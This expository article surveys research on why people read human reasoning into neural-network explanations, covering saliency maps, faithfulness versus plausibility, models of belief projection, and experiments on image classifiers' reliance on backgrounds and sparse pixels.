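# Anthropomorphism in explanations of neural networks: why people read human reasoning into them

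## Saliency maps, faithfulness and anthropomorphism

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the study of methods for showing people why a machine-learning model produced a particular output. These methods are needed most for deep neural networks, whose outputs come from millions of learned numbers that nobody can interpret as reasons. For images, the usual explanation is a saliency map, or heat map, an overlay that marks how much each pixel or region supposedly matters to the output.

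People who read a saliency map tend to anthropomorphise the network by assuming that it weighed the same evidence they would have. They therefore find a map centred on the object in a photograph more convincing than one centred on the background, even though the network may have relied on the background. In *False Sense of Security in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Chung, Chung and colleagues (2024) list this tendency as one of five ways explanations mislead, alongside more technical faults such as maps that change when a little noise is added to the image.

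### From photograph to saliency map

An image classifier takes in a grid of numbers, the brightness of every pixel in each colour channel, and outputs a score for every category on a fixed list. A final step called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, trained such a network on 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories. Training adjusts the network's learned numbers to bring its probabilities closer to the correct label for each photograph. Each label is a single category for the whole picture, with no outline of the object, so the network can learn to use any pattern of pixels that predicts the label, wherever it is in the picture.

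An attribution method assigns importance scores to the parts of an input. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) formally defines an attribution for an input with n parts as a list of n numbers. Each number is one part's contribution to the output, measured against a neutral baseline such as an all-black image. For an image, the numbers form a saliency map when displayed over the pixels.

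Five saliency methods recur in the literature. The simplest, described in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013), takes the gradient of the class score with respect to each pixel. The brightest pixels are those where a small change would move the score most. Grad-CAM (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) averages the gradients for each filter in the network's last convolutional layer, weights the filter's output by that average, and sums the results into a coarse heatmap. Integrated Gradients (Sundararajan and colleagues) accumulates gradients along a straight path from a baseline image to the real one, so that the pixel scores sum to the difference between the network's outputs for the two images. Layer-wise relevance propagation, introduced in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach,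 Binder and colleagues, 2015), starts with the output score and divides it backwards, layer by layer, among the units that fed into it, keeping the total constant down to the pixels. Occlusion, which Zeiler and Fergus used, moves a grey square over the image and records how far the probability of the correct class falls at each position.

These procedures can produce different results for the same network. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a one-variable function whose output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so the gradient method assigns x no importance, even though x is the only input and raising it from 0 to 2 changes the output from 0 to 1. Integrated Gradients assigns x the full change of 1. A saliency map is therefore an estimate that depends on the method as well as the network.

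Some researchers who developed early saliency methods expected the maps to highlight the object being classified. Simonyan and colleagues thought one could expect the most influential pixels to match the object's location. Selvaraju and colleagues said that a "good" visual explanation should localise the target category in the image. Zeiler and Fergus instead asked whether a classifier identifies the object or just uses the surrounding context. In the three photographs they show, the probability of the correct class dropped sharply when a square covered the object. When the square hid a Pomeranian's face but not its ball, the network's top answer became "tennis ball". Three photographs are weak evidence about classifiers in general, and later experiments measured reliance on backgrounds far more widely.

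Selvaraju and colleagues found that a network they had trained relied on a spurious correlation, a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but stops doing so when conditions change. The network learned to tell doctors from nurses on pictures from an image search engine, in which 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. It was accurate on further pictures from the same search engine, but its accuracy fell to 82% at test time. The saliency maps highlighted faces and hairstyles, and hairstyle was a spurious cue for profession. After the researchers added female doctors and male nurses to the training set, the retrained network reached 90% accuracy on a more balanced test set.

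### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate two qualities of an explanation that researchers had often conflated. Faithfulness is how accurately the explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process. Plausibility is how convincing it is to people. The phrase "reasoning process" is borrowed from human psychology. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) refers to the intermediate computations that influenced the output, which is closer to something testable.

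An explanation can be plausible or faithful without being both. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a system in which one component makes the decision and a second component, trained on explanations that people wrote, produces a justification. The justifications will sound good because they imitate good ones, but nothing makes them match the computation behind the decision. Conversely, the retraining result suggests that the doctor and nurse maps were accurate about the network, but few people would accept a hairstyle as grounds for calling someone a nurse.

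Readers also cannot tell by inspection whether an explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that if people understood the model well enough to judge this, they would not need the explanation. People's ratings of an explanation therefore measure its plausibility, even if the questionnaire asks about faithfulness.

An explanation can measurably help its users and still be entirely unfaithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg show this with an extreme, fictional example of a system that highlights words in a text. It highlights random content words when its output is correct and random punctuation marks when its output is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the outputs with sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though none of the highlights show what influenced the output.

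The usual ways of scoring plausibility also favor explanations that cite the evidence people would cite. According to *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), researchers generally compare the model's explanation with a human one and count closer agreement as greater plausibility. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) objects that the prior knowledge behind such scores is independent of the model, so agreement with it gives no information about the model's inner mechanism. That seems right unless someone has shown separately that the model relies on the same evidence as people do.

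Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. They imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with such an explanation. The judge takes the explanation for the model's actual grounds, but would have hesitated if it had been implausible.

Full faithfulness is probably unattainable. Selvaraju and colleagues note that a fully faithful explanation of a deep network would be the network's entire description, which nobody could understand. Any shorter account omits something, so Jacovi and Goldberg call for grading explanations by degree of faithfulness rather than labeling them faithful or unfaithful. How to measure that degree is still unsolved. Researchers can't observe the decision process directly, so they use proxy measures that rest on different assumptions, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models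 with Varied Explanations* reports that the conclusions from these measures can vary across tasks and models.

### Two senses of ground truth

In *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) distinguish two meanings of "ground truth", the standard against which an explanation is checked. The first concerns the process that generated the data, and refers to the features responsible for the label in the world. The second concerns the model, and refers to the features that actually influence its prediction, even if it relies on a spurious correlation. For example, the correct label for a photograph may be "train" because there is a train in it, while a network may output "train" because there are rails.

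*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) shows that an explanation can credit a feature the model never used. The paper studies Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players. Applied to a model, the method credits each feature with the average change in output when its value becomes known, across every order in which the values could become known. It does not specify how to fill in the values that are still unknown. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, using survey data on 25,535 people. Body mass index was not among the inputs. It received no credit when unknown values were filled in without regard to the known ones, but it did receive credit when they were filled in from the correlations in the data, because it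 varies with the other features.

Chen and colleagues call the zero true to the model and the non-zero score true to the data, and they argue that the choice between them depends on the purpose. Someone refused a loan wants to know what would change the output of the bank's model. In a test on records from a lending site, adjusting the features ranked highest by the model-true scores lowered the predicted risk of default far more than adjusting those ranked highest by the data-true scores. A biologist searching for the genes behind a drug response is not interested in one particular model. When the researchers simulated a response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, the data-true ranking recovered more of the 40 than the model-true ranking did.

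In their view, most uses of XAI aim to explain the model itself, and for those uses the model-true scores are the right ones. Researchers still pursue the other aim. *ExplainerPFN* (2026) estimates importance from data and predictions alone, without access to the model, so its scores can at most be true to the data.

Similarly, someone looking at a photograph can see the object that makes the label correct, but not the features that moved the network's output. They can easily use the object as ground truth in place of those features without noticing.

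### What anthropomorphization covers

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) defines anthropomorphism broadly as the attribution of human-like properties to non-human entities, including mental states, emotions, intentions and social capacities. *A Scoping Review of the Ethical Perspectives on Anthropomorphising* (2026) distinguishes a cognitive kind, the attribution of thinking, understanding and knowing, from affective and social kinds such as the attribution of empathy. Work on explanations mostly concerns a narrower form of the cognitive kind. According to Chung and colleagues, people anthropomorphize an explanation when they assume that the model's inference is closer to human inference than it really is. People make this assumption without testing it, both about the evidence the model uses and about the steps from that evidence to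 its output.

Three different things go under the name, and they need separate treatment.

One form of anthropomorphism is a way of talking. A taxonomy in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) lists phrases such as "the model sees" and "the model thinks". Specialists use similar phrases, as when Selvaraju and colleagues describe a Grad-CAM map as showing "where the model has to look". Freire and colleagues warn that experts who talk this way presuppose the understanding that is in dispute.

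Another is the belief that the network used the same evidence a person would have used. Chung and colleagues trace it partly to the old comparison between artificial networks and brains, which suggests that both must rely on similar features and logic. Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, build a formal model on the related idea that people who are given no explanation expect an AI to decide as they would.

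The last is a preference among explanations. People who hold the belief will favour maps that agree with it. According to Chung and colleagues, this kind of mistaken evaluation happens regularly because there is no ground truth for explanations.

Mental language, the belief and the preference can each occur without the others. Someone who says "the network is looking at the water" uses mental language but may be right about the evidence, while an engineer who writes that the output depends on the pixels of the hull may be wrong without using any. A sales team may know that networks can rely on backgrounds and still put the object-centred map in the brochure because customers like it. Only the belief can be refuted by an experiment, by changing the picture and watching the output. The preference does more lasting damage because it leads people to leave out explanations that would have contradicted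 the belief.

### An invented example: the boat classifier

In a hypothetical example, a classifier gives the label "boat" a score of 0.92 for a photograph of a sailing boat on a lake. Someone erases the boat, fills the gap with water, and runs the classifier again. In another copy, they leave the boat and erase the water.

| Picture | Score for "boat" | Fall from the full photograph |
|---|---|---|
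| Full photograph | 0.92 | n/a |
| Boat erased | 0.85 | 0.07 |
| Water erased | 0.20 | 0.72 |

The last column shows a common measure of importance, which Miró-Nicolau and colleagues write as the model's output on the full input minus its output with one component removed. By that measure, the water matters about ten times as much as the boat.

Suppose two attribution methods each produce a map for the full photograph. Map A is bright on the hull and sail, and map B is bright on the water. Map B is the faithful one, but most readers would prefer map A, because the hull and sail are what they would point to if asked how they knew it was a boat. Map A shows why "boat" is the correct label, but it doesn't show what the model relied on.

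A network that relied on hulls and one that relied on water would both output "boat" here, and both would do well on any test set in which the boats are afloat. A reader who sees the right label beside a map of the hull may find that both match their own judgement, but neither is evidence of what the network used. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a review of how researchers evaluate explanations, reports a similar complaint that checking whether an explanation "looks reasonable" tests the model's accuracy but not the explanation's faithfulness. Telling the two networks apart requires pictures of boats without water or water without boats, such as a boat on a trailer or an empty lake. The copy with the boat erased is one such picture, and the classifier gives it 0.85 for "boat".

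Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) give a similar example from a real network in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*. The network correctly labelled a photograph "train", and the saliency map marked the lines beneath the train. The network also gave that label to a picture with no train but with edges that resemble rails. They suggest, only as a possible interpretation, that the network had learned to recognise trains when rails are present.

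Their caution is reasonable. A map may highlight the background because the network relied on it or because the attribution method went wrong. Sundararajan and colleagues found that none of the empirical tests they could think of distinguished a fault in the model from a fault in the method. A reader who assumes the network used the boat will blame the method and discard map B.

In the invented case, the erasure scores settle the dispute, but only on the assumption that erasing the water has no other effect. Editing a real photograph can produce a picture unlike anything in the training data, and Sundararajan and colleagues point out that a score may fall for that reason alone. The scores also don't show how boat and water combine. If their contributions were independent, erasing both would leave 0.13, but we can't tell from the three numbers whether it would. Jacovi and Goldberg list that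 kind of independence among the assumptions behind heat maps, but they do not endorse it.

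## How readers project their own reasoning onto a network

A reader who prefers the map of the hull and sail rarely argues for it. Spelled out, the argument would go roughly like this:

1. The network answered "boat", as I would.
2. I can tell it is a boat by looking at the boat.
3. The map marks the boat.
4. So the network reached its answer the way I reach mine.

Readers who haven't seen a network's answer have to guess it, and they usually start from what they would answer themselves. Psychologists call this belief projection, which means using one's own judgement as the first guess about what another agent or a machine will decide and why.

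The first line is often true, but a network that relied on the water would give the same answer. Freire and colleagues argue more generally that human-like performance need not come from a human-like mind.

The second line is a claim about the reader's own mind, and it rests on introspection, which is less reliable than it feels. People may also recognise a distant smudge as a boat partly because it is on a lake.

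The third line is true of the picture on the screen, but it is true of the network only if the map is faithful.

Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion doesn't follow. A faithful heat map of the boat shows only a location. The map would be bright in about the same place whether the network responded to the outline of the hull, the weave of the sailcloth or a number painted on the bow. It also doesn't show the network's steps, so it can't show that they resemble a person's.

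### Anthropomorphism and the opposite error

Comparative psychologists, who compare the minds of different species, have argued about this kind of mistake for more than a century. The philosopher Cameron Buckner applies their work to neural networks in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligences*, which defines the error of anthropomorphism as attributing human-like psychological traits to nonhumans without enough empirical evidence. On this definition, making the attribution without that evidence is a mistake even if it turns out to be correct.

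The traditional safeguard is Morgan's Canon, the psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan's rule against explaining an animal's behaviour by a higher mental process when a lower one would explain it fairly. Experimenters apply the rule by looking for a problem that only the higher process could solve. For the boat classifier, the photograph of a boat on a trailer would be such a problem.

The opposite error is anthropocentrism, which treats the human way of doing something as the only one that counts. In *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, Buckner (2021) gives the example of assuming that only animals that navigate by sight can have mental maps, when bats and dolphins might build theirs by echolocation. In a worse version, which he calls anthropofabulation, people measure nonhumans against an inflated picture of human thought. For example, some researchers compared children sitting on a caregiver's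 lap with chimpanzees facing strangers behind Plexiglas, and overlooked how much the children's surroundings might have helped them.

A reader can make both errors with the same classifier. They conclude that the network thinks like a person if the ship's hull is highlighted, and that it is broken if the water is. In both cases they have compared the network to a person and learned little about the network itself.

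Buckner's best evidence against the second reaction comes from adversarial examples, images designed to make a network give an answer that people find absurd. He reports experiments by Ilyas and colleagues, who trained networks only on such images and found that they could still classify ordinary photographs. When the researchers instead removed the features that made networks vulnerable, performance on ordinary photographs dropped. The features therefore carry information about the categories, even though people don't use them. Buckner concludes that their strangeness alone doesn't show that using them is a mistake. That seems right for features that keep predicting the label, but not for a spurious correlation such as the hairstyle cue for nurses.

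Buckner also gives reasons to doubt the reader's claim to know how they recognised the boat. He separates explanatory questions, about what caused a decision, from justificatory ones, about why the decision was correct. People tend to assume that their justification for a decision is also its cause, but several lines of research suggest otherwise. Split-brain patients have had the connections between the two halves of their brain surgically cut, so experimenters can show an instruction such as "get up and walk" to the right half only. The patient gets up. When the experimenter asks why, the left half, which handles most language, makes up a plausible reason, such as wanting a Coke from the kitchen. In experiments on choice blindness, people with intact brains choose an item, and the experimenter then hands them a different one. Most justify the choice they didn't make, often without noticing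 the switch.

If the reader's "I looked at the boat" is a justification of this kind, then comparing it with the heat map means comparing what the network supposedly used with what the reader would say to defend the label. The reader's visual system may have done something different from both.

People also seem to prefer justifications to causal explanations. Buckner describes a system by Ehsan and colleagues that recorded people's spoken reasons while they played the video game Frogger, then learned to attach similar reasons to a network's moves. Its designers conceded that the features mentioned in these reasons had no direct causal link to the moves. Participants still preferred these reasons to more causally accurate alternatives. But the most accurate alternative consisted of numerical confidence values, so participants may simply have preferred sentences to numbers.

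### Why projection is a reasonable first guess

*Position: Stop Making Unscientific AGI Performance Claims* (2024) summarises a psychological theory that people interpret an opaque technology through their own experience because it is the most readily available guide. This makes the technology easier to learn about and may help them predict its behaviour. Yang and colleagues cite similar findings that when we know nothing about another person's preferences, we begin by assuming they resemble ours.

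Readers can predict a good classifier's answers well by assuming that it reasons as they do. Suppose a network labels 95 of 100 photographs correctly and a reader can easily label all 100. If the reader predicts that the network will always agree with them, they will be right 95 times. They would find it hard to do better without studying the network's errors.

People who project their own reasoning onto a network can sometimes predict its answers, even for images made to fool it. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, showed 200 people 48 images that look meaningless or abstract but that the network AlexNet had classified as familiar objects such as a bagel or a pinwheel. Each image came with two labels, the network's and one drawn at random from the labels of the other images, and participants had to pick the network's. Across eight experiments of this general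 kind, people could anticipate the network's answers.

Buckner takes these results to mean that networks capture part of human perceptual similarity. An inkblot can look like a duck without anyone thinking it is one, but when a network has to choose from a fixed list of labels, its answer can't show the difference between looking like a duck and being one. On this reading, people and networks share some evidence, at least about rough resemblance.

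The agreement depends on the images, however. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020) describes an experiment with images that look like television static, each of which a network had confidently assigned to one of 1,000 categories. Participants saw three images at a time and chose the one that best matched a named category. They agreed with the networks only as often as chance would predict, whether the images were made to fool AlexNet or ResNet-18.

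These experiments concern which label a network gives. Someone can predict the labels well and still be wrong about the evidence the network uses. For example, they may correctly predict that a classifier will label a photo "boat" without realizing that it relies on the water in the picture. Predicting labels correctly probably also makes people more confident in their guesses about the evidence, even though they get no feedback on those guesses.

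### A model of what readers infer from a map

Yang and colleagues built a mathematical model of belief projection. It predicts the probability that a reader will assign to each label the network might have chosen, after the reader sees an image and a saliency map.

The theory starts with a prior, P(c | x), the probability that the reader gives to label c before seeing any map. It attributes this prior to the reader's own judgement about the image. The researchers measured the prior as the share of people who expected label c when they saw the image alone, rather than calculating it from the theory.

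The next part is a likelihood, p(e | c, x), which expresses how well the map fits the idea that the network answered c. The reader is supposed to imagine the map they would draw themselves to explain label c, and to compare it with the map on the screen. The closer the match, the higher the likelihood:

p(e | c, x) = λ · exp(−λ · (1 − s))

Here s is the similarity between the two maps, and λ is a positive number that sets how quickly the likelihood falls as they become less similar. λ is the only number in the model that the researchers fitted to their results. The exponential shape comes from the psychologist Roger Shepard, who found that people's willingness to generalise from one thing to another falls in roughly this way as the two become less alike. With λ = 5, each drop of 0.1 in similarity cuts the likelihood by about 40%.

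For s the model uses cosine similarity. If eᵢ is the brightness of pixel i in the map shown and dᵢ its brightness in the map the reader would draw, then

s = Σ eᵢdᵢ / (√Σ eᵢ² · √Σ dᵢ²)

The numerator is large when both maps are bright in the same places, and dividing by the denominator removes the effect of overall brightness. The score is 1 for two maps with the same pattern and 0 for two maps that share no bright pixels. On a four-pixel image, a map that marks the first two pixels and a map that marks only the first score 1/√2, or about 0.71.

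Bayes' rule then combines the prior and the likelihood, with the sum running over all the labels under consideration:

P(c | e, x) = p(e | c, x) · P(c | x) / Σ p(e | c′, x) · P(c′ | x)

Yang and colleagues illustrate the theory with an image that people at first expected the network to classify as "toaster", but that it had labelled "quill". The numbers below are invented for illustration, with λ = 5.

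| | Toaster | Quill |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Similarity of the map shown to the map the reader would draw | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Likelihood | 0.151 | 1.839 |
| Prior × likelihood | 0.110 | 0.497 |
| Posterior | 0.18 | 0.82 |

The likelihood for "quill" can exceed 1 because it is a density, and the final division rescales everything. After seeing the map, the reader's probability for "toaster" falls from 0.73 to about 0.18.

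With two labels, the odds of "toaster" against "quill" are the prior odds multiplied by exp(λ · (s for toaster − s for quill)), so the similarities affect the odds only through their difference. In this example, the map's similarity to the reader's quill map has to be about 0.2 higher than its similarity to their toaster map just to make the odds even.

Suppose the map highlights the kitchen counter in the background and has a similarity of 0.1 to both of the maps the reader would draw. The difference is zero, so the same formula leaves the probability of "toaster" at 0.73. The reader's guess about the network's answer hasn't changed, even though they have seen direct evidence that the network relied on something unexpected. The model doesn't represent the possibility that the network answered "toaster" because of the counter. Its hypotheses are labels, and it assumes that the reader interprets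 every map by the reasons they would have given for those labels.

### The preregistered study

Yang and colleagues tested the model on 89 images labelled by a standard classifier, ResNet-50. They chose 30 images that the network had labelled correctly and 59 that it had labelled incorrectly, a far higher error rate than it has on ordinary photographs. For each image, participants chose which of two labels they thought the network had given. One was always the true label. The other was the network's answer if it had been wrong, or a class it easily confused with the true one if it had been right. After Yang and colleagues excluded people who answered too fast, there were 41 participants who saw only the image and 46 who also saw a saliency map.

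To find out what maps a reader would draw, the researchers asked separate groups to outline regions of the images. After exclusions, 65 people remained in the group given the true labels and 72 in the group given the alternative labels. The researchers then averaged the outlines for each image and label.

Without maps, participants expected the network to give the true label in 73% of trials, well above the 50% expected from random guessing. The researchers then looked at fidelity, the proportion of participants' guesses that matched the network's answer.

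| | Image alone | Image and map |
|---|---|---|
| Network wrong (59 images) | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| Network right (30 images) | 0.86 | 0.83 |

Maps helped participants on images the network had got wrong, which is where projection misleads. But even with a map, participants did slightly worse than chance on these images. Across all 89 images, fidelity rose by an average of 8 percentage points, but it fell on 33 of them.

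The model reproduced this pattern without any information about which answers were wrong. Across images, its predicted fidelity correlated with participants' actual fidelity at 0.86. The data supported all six hypotheses that the researchers had preregistered (fixed before collecting the data), but the 0.86 correlation was not one of those hypotheses.

Part of that correlation must come from the prior, which the researchers measured on people doing nearly the same task. A stricter test is to compare the full model with one that uses only the prior. On images left out when fitting λ, the full model's mean squared error was 0.014 lower, so the likelihood also improved predictions. Replacing cosine similarity with a plain sum of pixel differences made predictions a little worse. Replacing the exponential with a curve that does not fall steadily made them about as bad as leaving out the maps.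 People therefore seem to have compared the maps with something like their own expectations.

The evidence for projection itself is weaker. Participants found the pictures easy, so those who expected the network to answer as they would and those who expected it to be right would make the same guess on nearly every trial. The study compared guesses with the true label rather than with each participant's own label. It can't distinguish people who project from people who have heard that image classifiers are accurate.

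The drawing task also assumed something worth testing, that people would justify a correct label by pointing at the object. Participants given true labels were told to enclose the named object, while those given alternative labels were told to enclose the regions they believed "the robot attended to". The researchers also dropped participants whose outlines differed too much from the group average, 95 of the 160 people in the true-label group. They had reason to suspect inattention, but the rule would also remove anyone who sincerely disagreed about what mattered.

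The setting was also narrow, since participants chose between two labels from one network, with maps from a single method. That method covers the image with 1,000 random soft masks and averages them, giving more weight to masks under which the network still favours the target label. The model might fit other maps equally well, but this study didn't test them. The experiment tested only the answers and didn't ask participants what evidence they thought the network had used, so it didn't test the theory's step from "it answered toaster" to "it used the toaster".

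### Projection when no answer is correct

One way to tell whether people are projecting onto a network or just expecting it to be accurate is to ask them about choices that have no right answer. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2025) reports an experiment of this kind with 300 people in the United States. Participants first made nine economic choices, such as how many of 100 tokens to give to a stranger. They then predicted what an AI chatbot (the language model GPT-4o) had chosen on behalf of a human user, and earned a bonus for coming close.

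The researchers describe a participant's prediction of the AI's choice as the average human choice with two adjustments. The first moves the prediction a fraction r of the distance from that average to the AI's actual choice. The second moves it a fraction ρ of the distance from the average to the participant's own choice. Someone with accurate beliefs would have r = 1 and ρ = 0.

Participants were far from that on both counts. They gave the stranger 27 tokens on average and predicted that GPT-4o would give 32, but it gave 49. Their average prediction was about a fifth of the way from the human average to the correct figure, and r was between 0.08 and 0.20 across the nine problems. Estimates of ρ ranged from 0.15 to 0.49. In the 100-token problem, ρ was about 0.35, so a participant who gave ten tokens more than average predicted that the AI would give about 3.5 tokens more than the average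 prediction.

To check whether participants were just repeating numbers they remembered, He and colleagues asked them to predict how an AI would share 200 tokens, a problem they had never answered for themselves. Generous people still expected the AI to be generous. Participants' choices in gambling problems were a much weaker guide to this prediction, which suggests that people project particular traits and don't simply favour high or low numbers.

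A later experiment asked 300 new participants to predict other people's choices instead of an AI's. Their own choices were linked to their predictions about as strongly as when participants predicted an AI's choices. On average, the coefficient for the AI was 0.87 times the coefficient for people. This fits the claim by Yang and colleagues that people model an AI as they would any other agent. Experience with AI tools made no clear difference.

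These results support the first step of the reader's inference, which is to expect the machine to answer as they would. However, the results come from a language model making choices about money, and participants predicted its choices without giving reasons for them. The size of r also depends on the AI, and a newer model might choose more like people do. People's tendency to predict their own answer should depend less on the model, because participants' predictions about the same AI still varied with their own preferences.

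### Readers who learn from the network's answers

In *CoAX*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) studied how people use explanations of predictions made from tabular data about wine quality, forest cover and income. Each case had five attributes, such as a wine's acidity and alcohol content. Some participants saw importance scores, which give only the size of each attribute's influence. Others saw signed attributions, which also show the label each attribute favoured. A third group saw no explanation.

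The researchers first asked 20 students to think aloud while guessing a model's predictions, and identified four strategies. They wrote each strategy as a small computer model and fitted it to the answers of 335 people online. The table shows the share of sessions that best matched each strategy when importance scores were on the screen. The ranges cover the three datasets.

| Strategy | What the person does | Share of sessions |
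|---|---|---|
| Attribution sum | Assigns each attribute a direction and adds up the scores | 37–39% |
| Sensitive-features categorization | Watches a few attributes that seem to separate the labels and ignores the explanation | 22–35% |
| Salient-features categorization | Takes the attributes with the highest scores and recalls cases with similar values | 18–37% |
| Importance categorization | Looks for patterns in the scores and ignores the attribute values | 3–7% |

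When participants saw signed attributions, the fitting matched them only to the attribution sum. Some students who saw importance scores stopped using the scores after these seemed to lead to wrong guesses, and went back to looking at the attributes.

In both CoAX and the model by Yang and colleagues, the influence of a comparison falls exponentially with dissimilarity. The reader in Yang's model compares the explanation with one they would have given, while the simulated person in CoAX compares the new case with remembered cases whose predictions they have already seen. CoAX gives more weight to recent cases and has no term for what the person would have decided.

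CoAX fits the data well overall. The accuracy of its simulated participants tracked that of real ones across conditions, with a correlation of 0.988, and it assigned higher probability to individual answers than three ordinary machine-learning models did. Its advantage is less certain for signed attributions, where a small neural network scored better on a measure that penalises extra parameters (21.3 against 25.7; lower is better).

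CoAX complicates the projection account more than it supports it, because it shows that people can learn to predict a model from its past answers and that some will drop an explanation that doesn't help. It doesn't refute the account, because participants had little opportunity to project their own reasoning. Bin Rawshan and colleagues chose topics to limit the effect of prior knowledge and replaced the labels with neutral names. Participants also saw the correct answers to ten practice cases in each session before the test began. Someone with no opinion about which soil goes with "Label 2" has nothing to project, whereas someone looking at a photograph of a boat has an opinion immediately and usually has no record of the network's earlier answers to check it against.

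## Experiments on what image classifiers rely on

An experimenter can test what a classifier relies on by changing part of the picture and running the classifier again, as in the boat example. This doesn't require a saliency map. Many such experiments measure background reliance, a classifier's use of pixels outside the object it is supposed to name.

### Objects pasted onto new backgrounds

Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, measured background reliance with a set of edited photographs called ImageNet-9. The photographs came from ImageNet, a standard collection for training and testing image classifiers. The researchers grouped some of its categories into nine broad classes, such as dog, insect and vehicle, and then edited the test photographs as follows:

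1. An algorithm separated the object in each photograph from its background.
2. The researchers pasted the object onto a background from another photograph of the same class, so an insect landed where another insect had been.
3. In a second version, they pasted it onto a background from a randomly chosen class, which gave no information about the correct label.

The background gap is a classifier's accuracy on the same-class version minus its accuracy on the random-class version. For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the gap was 6.0 percentage points (82.3% − 76.3%).

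Both versions contain cut-out objects, so any harm from the cutting and pasting should largely cancel when the two are compared. That harm was considerable, since the same network classified 96.2% of the original photographs correctly and lost 13.9 points even when the new background suited the object. Anyone who compared the random-class version with the originals would have attributed a loss of 19.9 points to the background, more than three times the gap between the two versions.

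The gap ranged from 6 to 14 points in five networks trained on ImageNet, and from 13 to 22 points in five trained on a smaller set limited to the nine classes. Xiao and colleagues found that neither the number of categories nor the number of photographs explained much of the difference.

For 87.5% of the objects in the same paper, the researchers could find a background that made the classifier name the background's class instead of the object's. This worst-case figure comes from a deliberate search and doesn't measure how often the classifier fails on ordinary photographs. The most effective insect background alone made the classifier answer "insect" for 52% of the objects from other classes.

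The researchers also estimated that a network needs the background to classify about 35% of images correctly. They counted images that the network classified correctly in the original but incorrectly when the object was on a random background. The estimate is probably too high. It has no same-class control, so it includes errors caused by the pasting. A random background can also point to a wrong class, which is worse for the classifier than having no background. Finally, the network was trained on the smaller training set, where background reliance was greater.

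### Context as evidence

Within a dataset, a picture's background is valid evidence of the object's class. Xiao and colleagues trained networks on pictures with the object removed, and these networks still classified 40–50% of test images correctly, against 11% for random guessing. A network that ignored backgrounds would therefore lose some accuracy on similar photographs. When the researchers trained a network on objects with random backgrounds, its accuracy rose by 17.3 percentage points on test pictures with backgrounds from random classes, but it did worse on the original photographs.

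People use context too, and may need it when an object is blurry or distorted. Xiao and colleagues thought their classifiers relied on backgrounds more than people do, because people can recognise most ImageNet objects by looking at the object. That is plausible, but they didn't test people on the edited pictures, so there is no human figure to compare with the background gap, which measures how much a network depends on the background.

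Networks that were more accurate on ImageNet were also better at classifying backgrounds alone. But their accuracy on objects with random backgrounds rose faster, and the background gap tended to shrink. Both can happen because a network can extract more information from the background while giving it less weight when the object is clear.

### Predictions from a few pixels

In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) removed pixels from images. They use "overinterpretation" for cases where parts of an image strongly support a classifier's prediction but contain nothing a person would recognise as relevant.

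To find such cases, they looked for a small set of pixels that alone would keep the classifier confident. They started with the full image and repeatedly masked the pixel whose removal lowered the classifier's confidence least. For larger images, they used gradients to choose many pixels to mask at a time. They then ran the classifier on only the remaining pixels and confirmed that it stayed confident.

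Researchers masked 95% of each image in CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten categories, leaving about 51 of the 1,024 pixels visible. The network ResNet20 classified 92.5% of the masked images correctly, the same as for full images, and its average confidence rose slightly. When the visible 5% of pixels were chosen at random, its accuracy fell to chance. Four people who tried to classify masked images produced using this and two other networks got 19.2% right, compared with a published estimate of roughly 94% for people looking at full CIFAR-10 images.

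On ImageNet, the Inception v3 network needed on average only 9% of an image's pixels to reach 90% confidence. These pixels were often near the borders, although the object is usually near the centre. For a photograph of a pizza, they were mostly on the plate and the table. For a giant panda they included bamboo, and for a traffic light they were in the sky.

But pixels that are sufficient for an answer need not be the ones that produced it. A network might respond mainly to the panda in the full photograph and still respond to bamboo when little else is left. Different sets of pixels can also be sufficient for the same answer. Two search procedures found different pixels in CIFAR-10 images, and a cluster along the bottom edge for ResNet20 resulted from how the search broke ties. One ResNet18 classified the remnants of images with 94.8% accuracy. When Carter and colleagues gave the same remnants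 to a second ResNet18, trained in the same way from a different random start, its accuracy was only 25.8%.

To test whether the remnants contained real patterns or only quirks of one network, the researchers trained new networks on the remnants alone. On CIFAR-10, the new networks did about as well as networks trained on full images. On ImageNet, with 10% of the pixels, they reached 71.4% accuracy, compared with about 77% for full images. The researchers concluded that the patterns are real features of the datasets. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the search chose pixels based on the first network's confidence in its answer. The positions of the remaining pixels may therefore encode that answer, and a new network could learn to predict it from them.

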